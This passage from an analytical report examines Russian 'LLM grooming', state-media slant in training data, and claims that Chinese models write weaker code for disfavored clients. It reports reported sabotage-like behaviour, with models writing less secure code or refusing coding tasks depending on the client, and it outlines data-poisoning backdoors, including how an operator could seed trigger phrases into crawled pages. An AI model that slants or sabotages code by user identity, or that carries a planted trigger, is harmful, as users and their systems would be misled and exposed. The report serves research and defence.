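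Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) replied in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Britain and Switzerland, asking each question four times in each country. Only 21 of the 416 answers, or 5%, supported a false claim. The share of answers that linked to a Pravda site was closer to NewsGuard's result, at 8% compared with 12%. Most of the answers with links refuted the claim or called it unverified, and only four used the link to support it.

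The wording of the questions probably explains much of the gap. Alyukov and colleagues took five of their questions from NewsGuard's report, but they phrased every question neutrally and asked for a yes or no. Two thirds of NewsGuard's prompts either assumed the falsehood or were designed to elicit it. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a warning to be careful, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. NewsGuard tested smaller services too, such as Inflection's Pi, and didn't publish separate results for each chatbot, so nobody can recalculate its rate for the four in the Harvard reply. Timing may also explain some of the gap, because the researchers ran their test on April 22, almost seven weeks after NewsGuard had published corrections that chatbots could find by searching the web.

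Alyukov and colleagues blame the Pravda links on "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. Three of their questions were about well-known claims, such as the claim that NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine, and none of the answers to those three linked to a Pravda site. The links appeared when they asked about obscure claims, such as the claim that the Pentagon supervised 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. The researchers argue that if grooming had worked, the links would have appeared across all kinds of questions.

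That argument works better for search than for training, because a model that had absorbed the network's claims in training might repeat them without linking to anything. The low rate of false answers is better evidence than the missing links, but it comes from only 13 questions. Manipulation can also create data voids, because no reliable newspaper covers an invented event. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could exploit such gaps deliberately, but they doubt that this one does, because the network copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not other media cover the subject.

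### Later audits

In October 2026, the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) tested the effect of data voids by asking AI models only about claims with little or no mainstream coverage. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated the claim in about 70% of answers, though many of these answers also said who had made the claim or cast doubt on it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it (about a fifth of all its answers), and Mistral in 48% (about a third of all its answers). When GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, the replies ranged from "no evidence" to a flat yes.

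The largest audit, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026), had a more reassuring result. It used 6,000 questions generated automatically from Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five leading models. Fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when the questions came from propaganda, and the rate was lower for questions from ordinary news. When models gave the Kremlin's view, they challenged it more than half the time.

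| Audit | Source of the questions | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false claims from the network, with many leading or malign prompts | 450 | 34% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 neutral questions, ten of them on narrow claims | 416 | 5% supported the claim |
| GDI, October 2026 | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 256 | About 70% repeated the claim, often with a warning |
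| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | Thousands of questions from propaganda and news | Nearly 90,000 | Under 10% agreed, even on propaganda topics |

These rates depend so heavily on the questions that none of them shows how often ordinary users encounter Russian propaganda. Measuring that would require records of what people ask, which the AI companies hold. Results also depend on whether a study counts false statements or links. FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), a think tank memo, found that major AI services cited propaganda favorable to US adversaries in most of their answers about international conflicts, but a chatbot can cite a propaganda site while giving a correct answer.

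*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study from a NATO-accredited center in Riga, analyzed the links in 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Sources owned or influenced by hostile states appeared in 34.6% of Russian-language answers, 9.8% of English ones and 4.0% of Latvian ones. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of the citations to those sources, while openly Russian state media and institutions dominated. The rate didn't rise before the vote, which suggests that the assistants' ordinary way of choosing sources mattered more than any coordinated campaign.

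The Latvian study also complicates the data void theory, because the hostile sources appeared most often for well-documented subjects. An assistant searching in Russian will find a lot of Russian state media even when good reporting exists. But the answers were generally factual, so the study is better evidence about which sources people see than about false claims.

A chatbot's answers can also change between audits. In late April 2026, Marchl and colleagues asked the free version of Claude about ten pro-Kremlin falsehoods. Claude repeated the falsehoods in three of 20 answers to innocent or leading prompts and two of ten answers to malign ones, citing RT and three Pravda sites. In the seven previous audits, only two of its answers had cited Pravda sites in support of a falsehood. Five answers repeating falsehoods are too few to establish a trend, particularly since Greene and Shapiro found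 that Claude almost always corrected the Kremlin's view.

### Pravda pages in Common Crawl

These audits mainly tested chatbots that could search the web. To study how propaganda could enter training data, DFRLab searched the Common Crawl web archive. *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026, found that the archive had collected roughly 40,000 pages from the network's English-language site by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. One monthly release of Common Crawl contains about 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 were in the same release, they would make up about one page in 50,000.

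The site's design helps crawlers. It has a sitemap, which lists its pages, and a robots.txt file, which tells crawlers where they may go. Plenty of honest websites have both. DFRLab found that a pro-Chinese operation called Glassbridge had mistakenly made its pages hard for crawlers to read. The pages load their text with JavaScript, code that runs in the reader's browser. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run JavaScript, so it saved empty pages. It could read the press releases on the same sites because they were in plain HTML.

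DFRLab then tested whether Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model that had not gone through post-training, had memorized any propaganda word for word. The researchers typed the first sentence of an article and checked whether the model continued with the rest. The model reproduced almost exactly a January 2023 RT article about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. The model also reproduced a press release from CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster.

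Neither text came from the Pravda network. Llama's training data ended in December 2023, before the network had published most of its articles, so DFRLab couldn't use the model to test them properly. The number of archived pages doesn't by itself show whether a model memorized their text. In a third case, Common Crawl had collected nearly 10,000 pages from Reliable Russian News, part of a Russian operation called Doppelgänger, but the model couldn't reproduce any of the passages DFRLab tried from the site. Meta may have filtered the pages out, or the model may have been trained on them without memorizing them.

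DFRLab nevertheless writes that "LLM training data has already been compromised". Its evidence supports this for a few items of ordinary state media, but not yet for the Pravda network. A model can also memorize an article without repeating its claims as true. For example, it may be able to recite RT's story about the laboratories and still tell a user that the story is false.

### Could flooding plant a backdoor?

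The case for worrying about a few thousand web pages rests largely on an October 2025 experiment. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models from scratch on clean text plus a small number of poisoned documents. Banerjee and Aarne report that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, so the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the data. The poisoned documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

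Each poisoned document began like an ordinary text, then contained a short trigger phrase followed by random words. After training, the model produced gibberish when the trigger appeared and behaved normally otherwise. The researchers planted this simple behavior partly because it was easy to measure.

Common Crawl contains 160 times as many Pravda pages as the experiment needed, but the comparison is misleading. The experiment's trigger appeared nowhere else in the training data, so nothing contradicted what the 250 documents taught. A claim about the war in Ukraine has to compete with a huge amount of other text about the war, so its share of the data probably does matter. The experiment also only had to teach the model to produce gibberish, which is the same kind of response every time. Persuasion requires a model to apply a point of view to new questions, and the opinions planted with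 poisoned ratings in the BenchDoor experiments often failed to carry over in this way. A secret loyalty would require still more, since the model would have to recognize which actions help its principal.

A real attack would also face practical obstacles. The experiment tested models that had only been pre-trained, while a chatbot also goes through post-training, which might weaken the backdoor. The researchers put all 250 documents directly into the training data, whereas the Pravda network's pages first have to get through a lab's filters. Removing duplicates could eliminate many of those pages, because the same articles appear on site after site.

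Nothing in these studies suggests that the network's pages contain a deliberate trigger. The spelling "BRIKS" could become an accidental one, since a model might learn that text containing it tends to favor the Kremlin, but few users will ever type it. Still, the operators could add a rare phrase to thousands of pages in a day, and crawlers already visit the sites, so they could attempt a narrow backdoor, such as a code word that makes a model produce one set sentence. Larger models may not be safer, since Banerjee and Aarne cite a study of 24 models in which larger ones learned harmful behavior from small amounts of poisoned data more quickly. Pliny the Liberator's reported success with DeepSeek R1 suggests that an outsider can sometimes get such material into a real model.

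### What developers can block

Blocking known sites from search is the simplest defense, and some companies seem to do this. Greene and Shapiro found that Gemini cited no Kremlin domains. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers out of 34 that drew on those sites fell from 30 to one. But the list didn't clearly change how often Claude agreed with the false claims. This fits NewsGuard's warning that the same stories remain available from the original sources and that the network keeps adding new domains.

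AI companies have disclosed little about how they handle propaganda sites. The think tank Demos analyzed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by another Russian propaganda outlet, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, and found that about one in six supported or amplified them. In response, OpenAI said that ChatGPT filters harmful content and that the company works to detect covert influence campaigns, while Mistral said it was constantly improving its defenses, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). As reported, neither company said which sites it blocks or whether it removes them from training data. Reporters Without Borders also found that most chatbots still gave users access to sanctioned Russian outlets, even though the European Union has blocked RT and Sputnik since 2022, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda*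 (2026).

Alyukov and colleagues would rather fill the gaps in reliable coverage. They suggest that search companies warn chatbots when a question falls into one of these data voids, and work with news organizations to publish reliable material on neglected subjects. DFRLab recommends that developers check archives such as Common Crawl for known propaganda before training on them. It is most concerned about smaller developers and makers of open-weight models, who depend more on public archives and may filter them less carefully.

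Articles that expose Pravda sites can also help the network. Marc Faddoul, director of the nonprofit AI Forensics, told NewsGuard that these articles often link to the sites, and that search engines may rank the sites higher because of those links.

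## State-controlled news in training data

The propaganda that DFRLab recovered from Meta's Llama came from ordinary state media, which had been publishing large amounts of text online for years, mostly to persuade people. *State media control influences large language models*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues (Nature, May 2026), examines how such text affects AI models. Drawing on six studies, five about China and one comparing 37 countries, the paper argues that governments that control the news at home already influence American models they have no power to regulate.

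The China studies rely on two collections of what the researchers call state-coordinated media. One has about 530,000 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had linked to scripts from the central government. Both party and commercial newspapers printed them. The other has nearly 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app for studying Xi Jinping's ideas. Alibaba developed the app, reportedly with the Communist Party's Publicity Department.

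### Official wording in an open dataset

AI companies keep most details of their training data secret, so the first study searched CulturaX, a public dataset made from Common Crawl. Its Chinese part has about 189 million documents. The researchers compared the five-word sequences in each document with those in the state articles, scored the overlap from 0 to 1, and counted scores of 0.2 or higher as matches. Two assistants checked a sample of pairs that scored just above 0.2. One judged that 86% of the pairs involved copying from each other or from a common source, and the other judged that 95% did.

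About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part. The rate was 3% to 24% for documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, and close to the average for documents about soccer or the weather.

Waight and colleagues put the total at about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. For that figure, they counted state wording wherever it appeared on the web, but counted Wikipedia only by its own web address. When they made the comparison fairer by searching for Wikipedia's text in the same way as for the state articles, the ratio fell to about 12, which is still large.

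Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked every known state site would miss most of them. The ten sites with the most matches included a biotech company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading fiction. Most matching documents shared passages with a state article rather than reprinting it in full. The researchers think standard official phrases spread across the Chinese internet, often without anyone ordering a particular website to use them. The 1.64% is therefore a better measure of how widely official wording has spread than of how many propaganda articles the data contains.

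State sites are well represented too. A 2025 paper searched Common Crawl for 326 Chinese government and state media domains and found content from 325, according to a summary by Lantern, which makes software for getting around censorship.

The second study tested whether American companies had filtered this material out before training. Five OpenAI and Anthropic models received the first ten words of each of 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state articles. The models wrote a near copy of the other ten words for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. One completed phrase was a list of official doctrines, from Deng Xiaoping Theory to Xi Jinping's Thought.

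The models had very probably seen the state phrases in training, though perhaps on a company's website rather than in a newspaper. Because official prose is formulaic, the researchers tested whether the models could simply have guessed the wording, by looking at how each opening continued elsewhere in CulturaX. About 6% of the state openings had only one continuation, compared with 44% of the ordinary openings, so the state phrases should have been harder to guess.

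### Training a model on scripted news

The third study tested whether reading such text changes a model's answers. The researchers chose Llama 2 13B, a Meta model that had seen very little Chinese, and continued its pre-training on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

- scripted news articles;
- unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length;
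- web pages without the official wording.

Each version then got the same post-training on about 6,700 mostly English examples. The researchers asked every version 144 questions in Chinese about China, and used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was more favorable to China than the answer from a version with no extra Chinese text.

After retraining on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favorable answer almost 80% of the time, where 50% would have meant no change. This figure measures how often the answers changed, but not how much. When asked whether China was an autocracy, for example, the original model said yes. After 64,000 training examples, the version trained on scripted news called China a democracy, the one trained on unscripted news called its system a hybrid, and the one trained on web pages still called it autocratic.

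All three sets made the answers more favorable, but the scripted news had the strongest effect. Party officials control the unscripted newspapers too, so the scripts seem to have an effect beyond that of ordinary state control. However, the topic categories were broad, so some of the difference could come from the subjects the articles covered.

An anonymous referee, whose report Nature published with the paper, found the result unsurprising because the experiment trained a fairly small model on almost nothing but propaganda, whereas a company mixes such text with neutral and critical material. Waight and colleagues replied that they had also tested ordinary web pages and had put the model through post-training. But they accept that they don't know how closely the experiment resembles commercial training. They also added the state news late in training, and the text a model is trained on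 last tends to influence it more.

The researchers partly answered the objection with further tests. They found the same pattern in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. The effect shrank when they translated the post-training examples into Chinese, which suggests that ordinary post-training in a language can weaken a slant the model picked up from that language. A company that does most of its post-training in English might leave more of the slant in place.

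The slant was strongest when the question was in Chinese, and it carried over most to languages that share characters with Chinese, such as Japanese. The researchers could then look for the same pattern in commercial models, whose training they couldn't alter.

### The same question in Chinese and English

For the fourth study, nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, one to a question asked in Chinese and the other to the same question in English. The researchers translated the answers into one language, and the assistants couldn't tell which was which. On questions about China, they picked the answer to the Chinese question as more favorable 75.3% of the time. On other subjects, they did so 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance.

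The researchers then used AI models to judge answers to a larger set of questions. The answer to the Chinese-language version of a question was more favorable to China in 69% of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet, 73% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude 3 Opus. Within each company, the more capable model had the higher percentage. Several models were also more favorable to Russia and North Korea when the question was in Chinese.

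Test questions such as "Is Xi Jinping a dictator?" may not resemble what people type. The fifth study therefore used 822 real prompts from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All mentioned Xi or the Communist Party. The gap between the languages appeared again.

The researchers estimated that only 1.7% of WildChat's Chinese conversations concerned Chinese politics. In a sample of 98 such conversations, 46 users wanted the chatbot to write something, such as a school essay or a work document, and 29 wanted information or an opinion. A slant could therefore end up in text that people hand in under their own names. But WildChat's users agreed to share their conversations in return for free access, so they may not be typical.

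These two studies show that the language of the question matters, but state control isn't the only possible reason. People who write in Chinese may think better of China's government than people who write in English, even where no official has scripted anything. Censorship could also produce the gap by deleting criticism, and the studies can't separate that from the effect of adding praise. Each result compares two answers without showing which is closer to the truth, so the English answer could be too harsh.

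A favorable tone is also different from a false claim. In a test by NPR and NewsGuard, popular chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods that China, Iran and Russia had spread (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*). Greene and Shapiro likewise found little agreement with Kremlin narratives. A model could pass both tests and still describe a government more warmly in one language than in another. Hendrix (2026) tells readers to expect chatbots to "parrot propaganda" in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, a stronger claim than the Nature paper's evidence about tone supports.

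### Press freedom in 37 countries

If state control of the news explains the gap, other countries with controlled media should show it too. The sixth study covered 37 countries, such as Vietnam, Türkiye, Poland and Sweden, where at least 70% of the national language's speakers live, so one government's media policy should affect much of the text in that language. The researchers asked four GPT and Claude models nearly 5,000 questions about the countries, their institutions and their leaders, in the national language and in English. They compared the results with press freedom scores from Reporters Without Borders.

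In countries with less press freedom, the models' answers in the national language were more favorable to those in power than their answers in English. In the countries with the freest media, answers in the two languages were similarly favorable, or those in the national language were slightly less so. Waight and colleagues suggest that competing newspapers may produce more negative coverage.

The pattern mostly held when the researchers compared against Spanish or Chinese instead of English, and when they used other measures of media freedom. It generally disappeared when they asked about the United States or China instead of the home country, so these languages don't simply make a model more positive about every government. Questions about individual leaders produced much smaller differences, especially with Claude, which tended to avoid judging politicians.

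This is a correlation, and only six of the countries fall in the lowest category of press freedom. Countries with free media also tend to be richer and to talk about politicians differently. The national study is most persuasive together with the Llama experiment, which shows that state news can cause such a slant. The national study adds evidence of a similar slant in commercial models where the theory predicts it.

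The paper took almost a year and a half to get through review, and by then companies had essentially retired the models it covered. The researchers therefore used newer models to repeat the memorization test, the comparison of Chinese with English, and the comparison of countries. They report in *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article in Good Authority, that the findings held. They tested GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's latest model, on 38 countries, and added recent models from DeepSeek and xAI. They haven't repeated the Llama experiment at the scale of a commercial model, which would be very expensive.

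### Institutions in free countries

A government can have a large influence on training text without censoring anyone. flyingpenguin's blog post *state media control influences llms just look at george washington* argues that the paper's criteria apply equally to American national stories in English-language sources, such as flattering accounts of the founders. The criticism is partly fair, because the researchers treat English as their main baseline and English text has slants of its own. But the schools, publishers and popular historians in the blog's example can contradict one another in print, while a Chinese newspaper that receives a script has much less choice.

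Waight and colleagues accepted the broader point and tested it with childhood vaccines. They collected official schedules from 59 countries and asked three models, in each country's main language, at what age a child should get a particular dose. Every model's most common answer was the American age. Where a country's schedule differed from the American one, the models still gave the American age 51% to 69% of the time.

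Local institutions also had some influence, and they had more when their country was home to nearly all of a language's speakers. Among schedules that differed from the American one, GPT-4o gave the correct local age an estimated 8% of the time for a country with 60% of its language's speakers, and almost 17% for a country with 98%. The bias toward the American schedule arose because American health advice was much more common in the training text, not because anyone at an American health agency was trying to change what a chatbot tells parents in another country. For a parent who follows the chatbot's answer, this bias could matter more than a warm description of a president.

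### When inherited bias would become planted

Waight and colleagues believe that the influence they found has so far been "indirect and unintentional". The dates support this view, since the scripted newspaper articles end in 2022 and ChatGPT appeared only in November of that year. Chinese officials almost certainly wrote the scripts to shape the opinions of human readers, not to influence models. The researchers add in Good Authority that they have no evidence of governments deliberately trying to influence models. They expect attempts in the future, though the Pravda network may already be one.

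Suppose the ministry with the disputed island tells every newspaper to call the island national territory, to convince its own citizens. A foreign model that learns the phrase has inherited a bias. Now suppose the ministry reads the Nature paper and tells the newspapers to remove their paywalls so that foreign labs will collect more of their articles. Any extra slant that results is planted, even if the wording of the articles stays the same.

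A harder case is a ministry that knows its news coverage influences AI models, welcomes the effect and carries on as before. This would still be inherited bias, because the ministry isn't producing the coverage in order to influence the models. To distinguish this from deliberate planting, an outsider would need evidence such as an instruction that mentions AI models, a budget for reaching them, or records of officials testing phrases on a chatbot before sending them to newspapers.

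Such a ministry could also get some idea of what works from the paper. The researchers expect an institution to have the most influence if it produces a lot of text on a subject, repeats the same phrases, and uses a language that is scarce in training data and spoken mainly in one country. State outlets also have an advantage because their articles are often free to read. Many independent newspapers charge readers, and the New York Times is suing to stop AI companies from using its work without payment. State media's share of the available news could therefore grow without any government planning it.

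### Less precise than an order

Using newspapers would give the ministry much less control than ordering a developer to train a model to say one particular sentence about the island. The ministry would probably get a general tendency instead of a fixed answer. The slant would be strongest in the national language, so a foreign diplomat who asked in English might hardly notice it. It might also spread to subjects the ministry didn't choose, as the models' favorable answers about North Korea in Chinese suggest. If the ministry later gave up its claim to the island, the old articles would remain in web archives.

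DeepSeek gives a rough idea of how much more a developer can do. Waight and colleagues compared its R1 model with GPT-4o and found R1's answers more favorable to China for 99% of the questions, in both Chinese and English. DeepSeek has to follow China's content rules and OpenAI does not, but the companies also use different training data, so the rules may not account for the whole gap.

State-controlled news can reach more labs than a government order to one company, because the articles can enter the training data of every lab that collects web pages. This includes labs in other countries that would refuse any request from the government.

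If a chatbot translated every question into English before answering, its answers would no longer differ between languages, but the model would still retain anything it had absorbed from state media. Searching the training data for official wording, as the researchers did with CulturaX, would find more of this material than blocking websites would. Developers would then have to decide whether to delete it, since a model that had never read Chinese state news would know less about China. To look for other governments' material, developers could start with *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), an open dataset of 118 million state media articles.

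## Claims that Chinese models sabotage code for disfavored users

Political training might also affect the code a model writes, which people often run without reading every line. Three companies have looked for this effect in Chinese models.

CrowdStrike, Booz Allen Hamilton and Hirundo have all reported that Chinese models write less secure code for clients Beijing dislikes. If a developer had trained a model to do this on purpose, the behavior would be a backdoor triggered by the client's identity. All three companies could gain business from alarm over these reports. CrowdStrike sells security software and services, Booz Allen Hamilton is a consulting firm that does security work for the US government, and Hirundo sells modifications that remove unwanted behavior from AI models.

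### DeepSeek-R1 and a control system in Tibet

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) was the first detailed account. The company ran the full open-weight version of DeepSeek-R1 itself, without the filters in DeepSeek's app. It wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas, such as databases and cryptography. The system prompt described the model as a helpful coding assistant, and 120 of its 121 versions added a phrase about the client that had nothing to do with the task, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". CrowdStrike sent each task with each version five times, for a total of 30,250 requests per model.

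A second AI model graded the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). With no added phrase, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time, close to the 16% that Lawfare gives for a Western open model in the same test. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%. R1 also wrote sound code for processing PayPal payments until CrowdStrike added that the client was a financial institution in Tibet. R1 then put secret values directly into the code, handled user data insecurely and produced a program that wasn't valid PHP.

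CrowdStrike calls the rise from 19% to 27.2% "almost 50%", but it is 8.2 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms. Each configuration produced 50 × 5 = 250 answers. For a rate p measured on n answers, the standard error, which is the typical size of a chance error, is √(p(1 − p)/n). The standard error is 2.5 points for the 19% and 2.8 points for the 27.2%. If the baseline also rests on 250 answers, the gap between the two rates has a standard error of about 3.8 points, so the gap is 2.2 standard errors. If the 19% were treated as exact, the gap would be 2.9 standard errors.

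Chance alone produces an upward gap of at least 2.2 standard errors about 1.4% of the time. That would be fairly persuasive if CrowdStrike had tested only one phrase, but it tested 120, so about two should show a gap this large even if none had any effect. The calculation also treats the 250 answers as independent, although five answers to the same prompt tend to resemble one another.

Part of the rise may be unrelated to Tibet. The Washington Post covered the research two months earlier and wrote that 22.8% of R1's answers contained flaws when the code was for an industrial control system, according to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors*. If that figure comes from the same configuration without a place name, adding Tibet raised the rate by only 4.4 points, from 57 flawed answers to 68, which is about 1.1 standard errors.

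CrowdStrike probably has the data for a much better test. Its appendix lists 13 named organizations, 12 general settings and nine geopolitical phrases, counting "none" as an option in each of the last two groups. This matches the total of 121 configurations if the company used the named organizations alone and combined every setting with every phrase (13 + 12 × 9). Tibet would then appear in 12 configurations, with 3,000 answers in total. Comparing those with the 3,000 answers that had the same settings but no geopolitical phrase would reduce the standard error of the gap to about one point. CrowdStrike reports that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong had statistically significant effects, and it may have pooled the answers this way, but it does not give the pooled rates or the statistical test.

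The grading adds some doubt. The AI grader was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable answers when checked against a human expert's scores for 85 of them. Random mistakes would tend to hide a real gap rather than create one, but the grader might judge a program more harshly if it contains words like "Tibet" or "Uyghur". A sample of 85 answers is too small to reveal such a bias, and CrowdStrike doesn't mention removing these words before grading.

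In a follow-up, the researchers asked R1 to build a website for a Uyghur community center. The site worked, but anyone could open its administration page, and R1 made severe security mistakes every time they repeated the request. A website for a football fan club had milder flaws, but CrowdStrike published no rates for that comparison.

R1 also refused 45% of coding requests for Falun Gong. In some cases, its displayed reasoning contained a detailed plan for the program, followed by a one-line refusal. Because CrowdStrike ran the model without outside filters, the refusals must have come from the model's own parameters. This is strong evidence that political training affected coding tasks, though refusing to write a program is very different from secretly weakening it.

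CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 specifically to write insecure code. But according to Cyber Daily, Adam Meyers, a senior CrowdStrike executive, warned companies that they might be using a "Loyal Language Model". The think tank FDD (2025) linked the findings to "adversarial influence and cyber espionage".

### An attempt to reproduce the result

Kroiz and Singh, in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, describe several attempts to reproduce the effect. They did the work in MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. When mild phrases had no clear effect, they tried blunt ones. They told R1 that it worked for a water-treatment supplier that promoted Falun Gong and wanted to take over its Chinese competitors, and in one version they linked the company to terrorists. They still found no reliable increase in flaws,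 and a test on 282 standard samples also showed no effect.

If Kroiz and Singh had 282 answers for each condition, they had roughly a two in three chance of detecting a rise as large as the one CrowdStrike reported. Their null result is therefore evidence against the claim but does not refute it. Another of their experiments could hardly have detected a rise, because its grader marked 85% of R1's answers as vulnerable even with no trigger. One commenter suspected that the tasks were too hard or the grader too strict, but after reading the answers concluded that R1 really was writing very insecure code.

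The difference between 85% and CrowdStrike's 19% shows how much these rates depend on the tasks and the grading. Kroiz and Singh warn that they have no background in security and that CrowdStrike left out many details of its experiment. If CrowdStrike published its 50 tasks and grading instructions, other researchers could settle much of this disagreement.

### Booz Allen's test of five models

Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (June 2026) compared four Chinese models with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The tests used eight coding tasks, 27 phrases about the client, and five longer descriptions of the user. The tasks included writing new programs, changing existing ones, and finding planted flaws. Booz Allen made 3,389 runs but scored only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities.

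Booz Allen reported that three of the four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the client was a US federal agency. Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130%. The scores of DeepSeek V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.5 also rose, one by 20% and the other by 5%. Kimi K2.5's score didn't change, and Claude's fell by 18%. Kimi also performed best overall of the five models, which fits poorly with the company's general warning about Chinese models.

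Booz Allen published no margins of error, and the sample was small. The 1,016 scored runs, if spread evenly over five models and 27 phrases, would give seven or eight programs for each combination. The company repeated its key tests up to 15 times, so some combinations had more, but a rise of 5% could easily be noise with so few programs. A rise of 130% is harder to attribute to noise, but it could come from a few extra flaws if the starting score was low, and the company doesn't explain how it calculated the score.

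Booz Allen also left 2,373 runs unscored, 70% of the total, which it attributes to refusals. But on its most politically sensitive requests, the models' average refusal rates ranged from 2% to 80%, and most were well below 70%. Some runs may instead have gone unscored because the task asked the model to find flaws and produced no new code. If a model refuses more often for one client than for another, comparing the scored programs is no longer fair, because the model may have refused the hardest or easiest requests.

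Booz Allen's best idea was to give each model matched requests about China and Russia. For example, it asked for a tool to detect Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, and a similar tool to detect Cozy Bear, a Russian one. If a model refuses only the first, a general objection to cybersecurity work for the US government wouldn't be enough to explain the refusal. The company writes that every Chinese model refused the China version and accepted the Russia version "in all cases", but its own chart shows that none of the models refused all the China-related requests.

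The company also recorded some of the models' reasoning. In one case, MiniMax quoted a rule against military assistance and considered refusing, but then wrote the program. The program tried to load six software packages that didn't exist. The conflict between helping and refusing may have made the code worse, but one program isn't enough evidence that the rule caused the mistakes.

Booz Allen concedes that it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally and calls its results a "snapshot in time from a single experiment". It still recommends that the US government ban Chinese models and promotes its own ability to test them.

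### Qwen3-Coder and the two defense contractors

Hirundo's design is the most careful of the three. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) describes how the company had a small version of Qwen3-Coder repeatedly build the same web service, which had to let users sign up, log in and store a private secret. Only the client named in the system prompt changed. The model built 190 apps for a US defense contractor, 190 for a Chinese defense contractor, 190 for a Hong Kong democracy group and 380 with neutral prompts.

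Comparing two defense contractors changes the client's nationality but not its line of work. The task came from BaxBench (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025), a public benchmark of 392 programming tasks that tests whether models can write the server side of an application correctly and securely. The grading was also more objective than in the CrowdStrike study, because the benchmark's software runs each app and attacks it. Hirundo counted an app as hackable if at least one attack succeeded.

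The attacks succeeded against 70% of the apps for the US contractor and 59% of those for the Chinese one, according to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), a summary by the news site anoni.net. The gap is 11 points, or about 2.3 standard errors. Hirundo's headline figure of 19% is the relative difference. Nearly half the apps for the Hong Kong group let any logged-in user read everyone else's secrets, compared with about a third of the apps for neutral prompts. When Hirundo added an instruction to write secure code, 74% of the US contractor's apps were hackable, compared with 59% of the neutral ones. These figures come from smaller groups of 70 apps per prompt.

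Hirundo's statistical tests found that chance was unlikely to explain any of the three gaps. But each gap uses a different pairing or measure. The first compares the US contractor with the Chinese one, the second counts only leaked secrets, and the third compares the US contractor with neutral clients after adding a security instruction. A researcher who can choose among many comparisons will often find a few that pass a test. Hirundo also chose the task because it had shown the clearest gap in a small trial of 11 tasks. If the company then collected fresh data, its estimate for that task may be sound, but it is weak evidence about the other tasks.

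Luria writes that the experiment proves "the vulnerability is in the weights", meaning the model's parameters. This was already clear from CrowdStrike's tests, which ran R1 without outside filters and changed only the prompt. In such a test, any difference in the answers has to come from how the parameters process the prompt.

In a second experiment, Hirundo tested whether political training causes the gap. The company retrained Qwen3-Coder to remove what it calls alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. After the retraining, the share of censored or slanted answers to Hirundo's own 500 political questions fell from 46.6% to 4%, and the three gaps in code security were no longer statistically significant.

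This is suggestive, but a gap can stop being significant without shrinking much. The proper test compares the gap before and after retraining. Both measurements are subject to chance error, so even if the 11-point gap had disappeared, the change would be only about 1.6 standard errors. The modified model also still had one significant gap between the US contractor and a neutral client. Hirundo attributes this to the type of organization rather than its country, but the same effect may also explain part of the original gap.

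Hirundo acknowledges in its appendix that the study can't show whether anyone created the gap deliberately. Luria's article goes further and compares the behavior to a "sleeper agent". By November 1, anoni.net had found no outside replication and no response from the Qwen team.

### Planted, learned by accident, or noise

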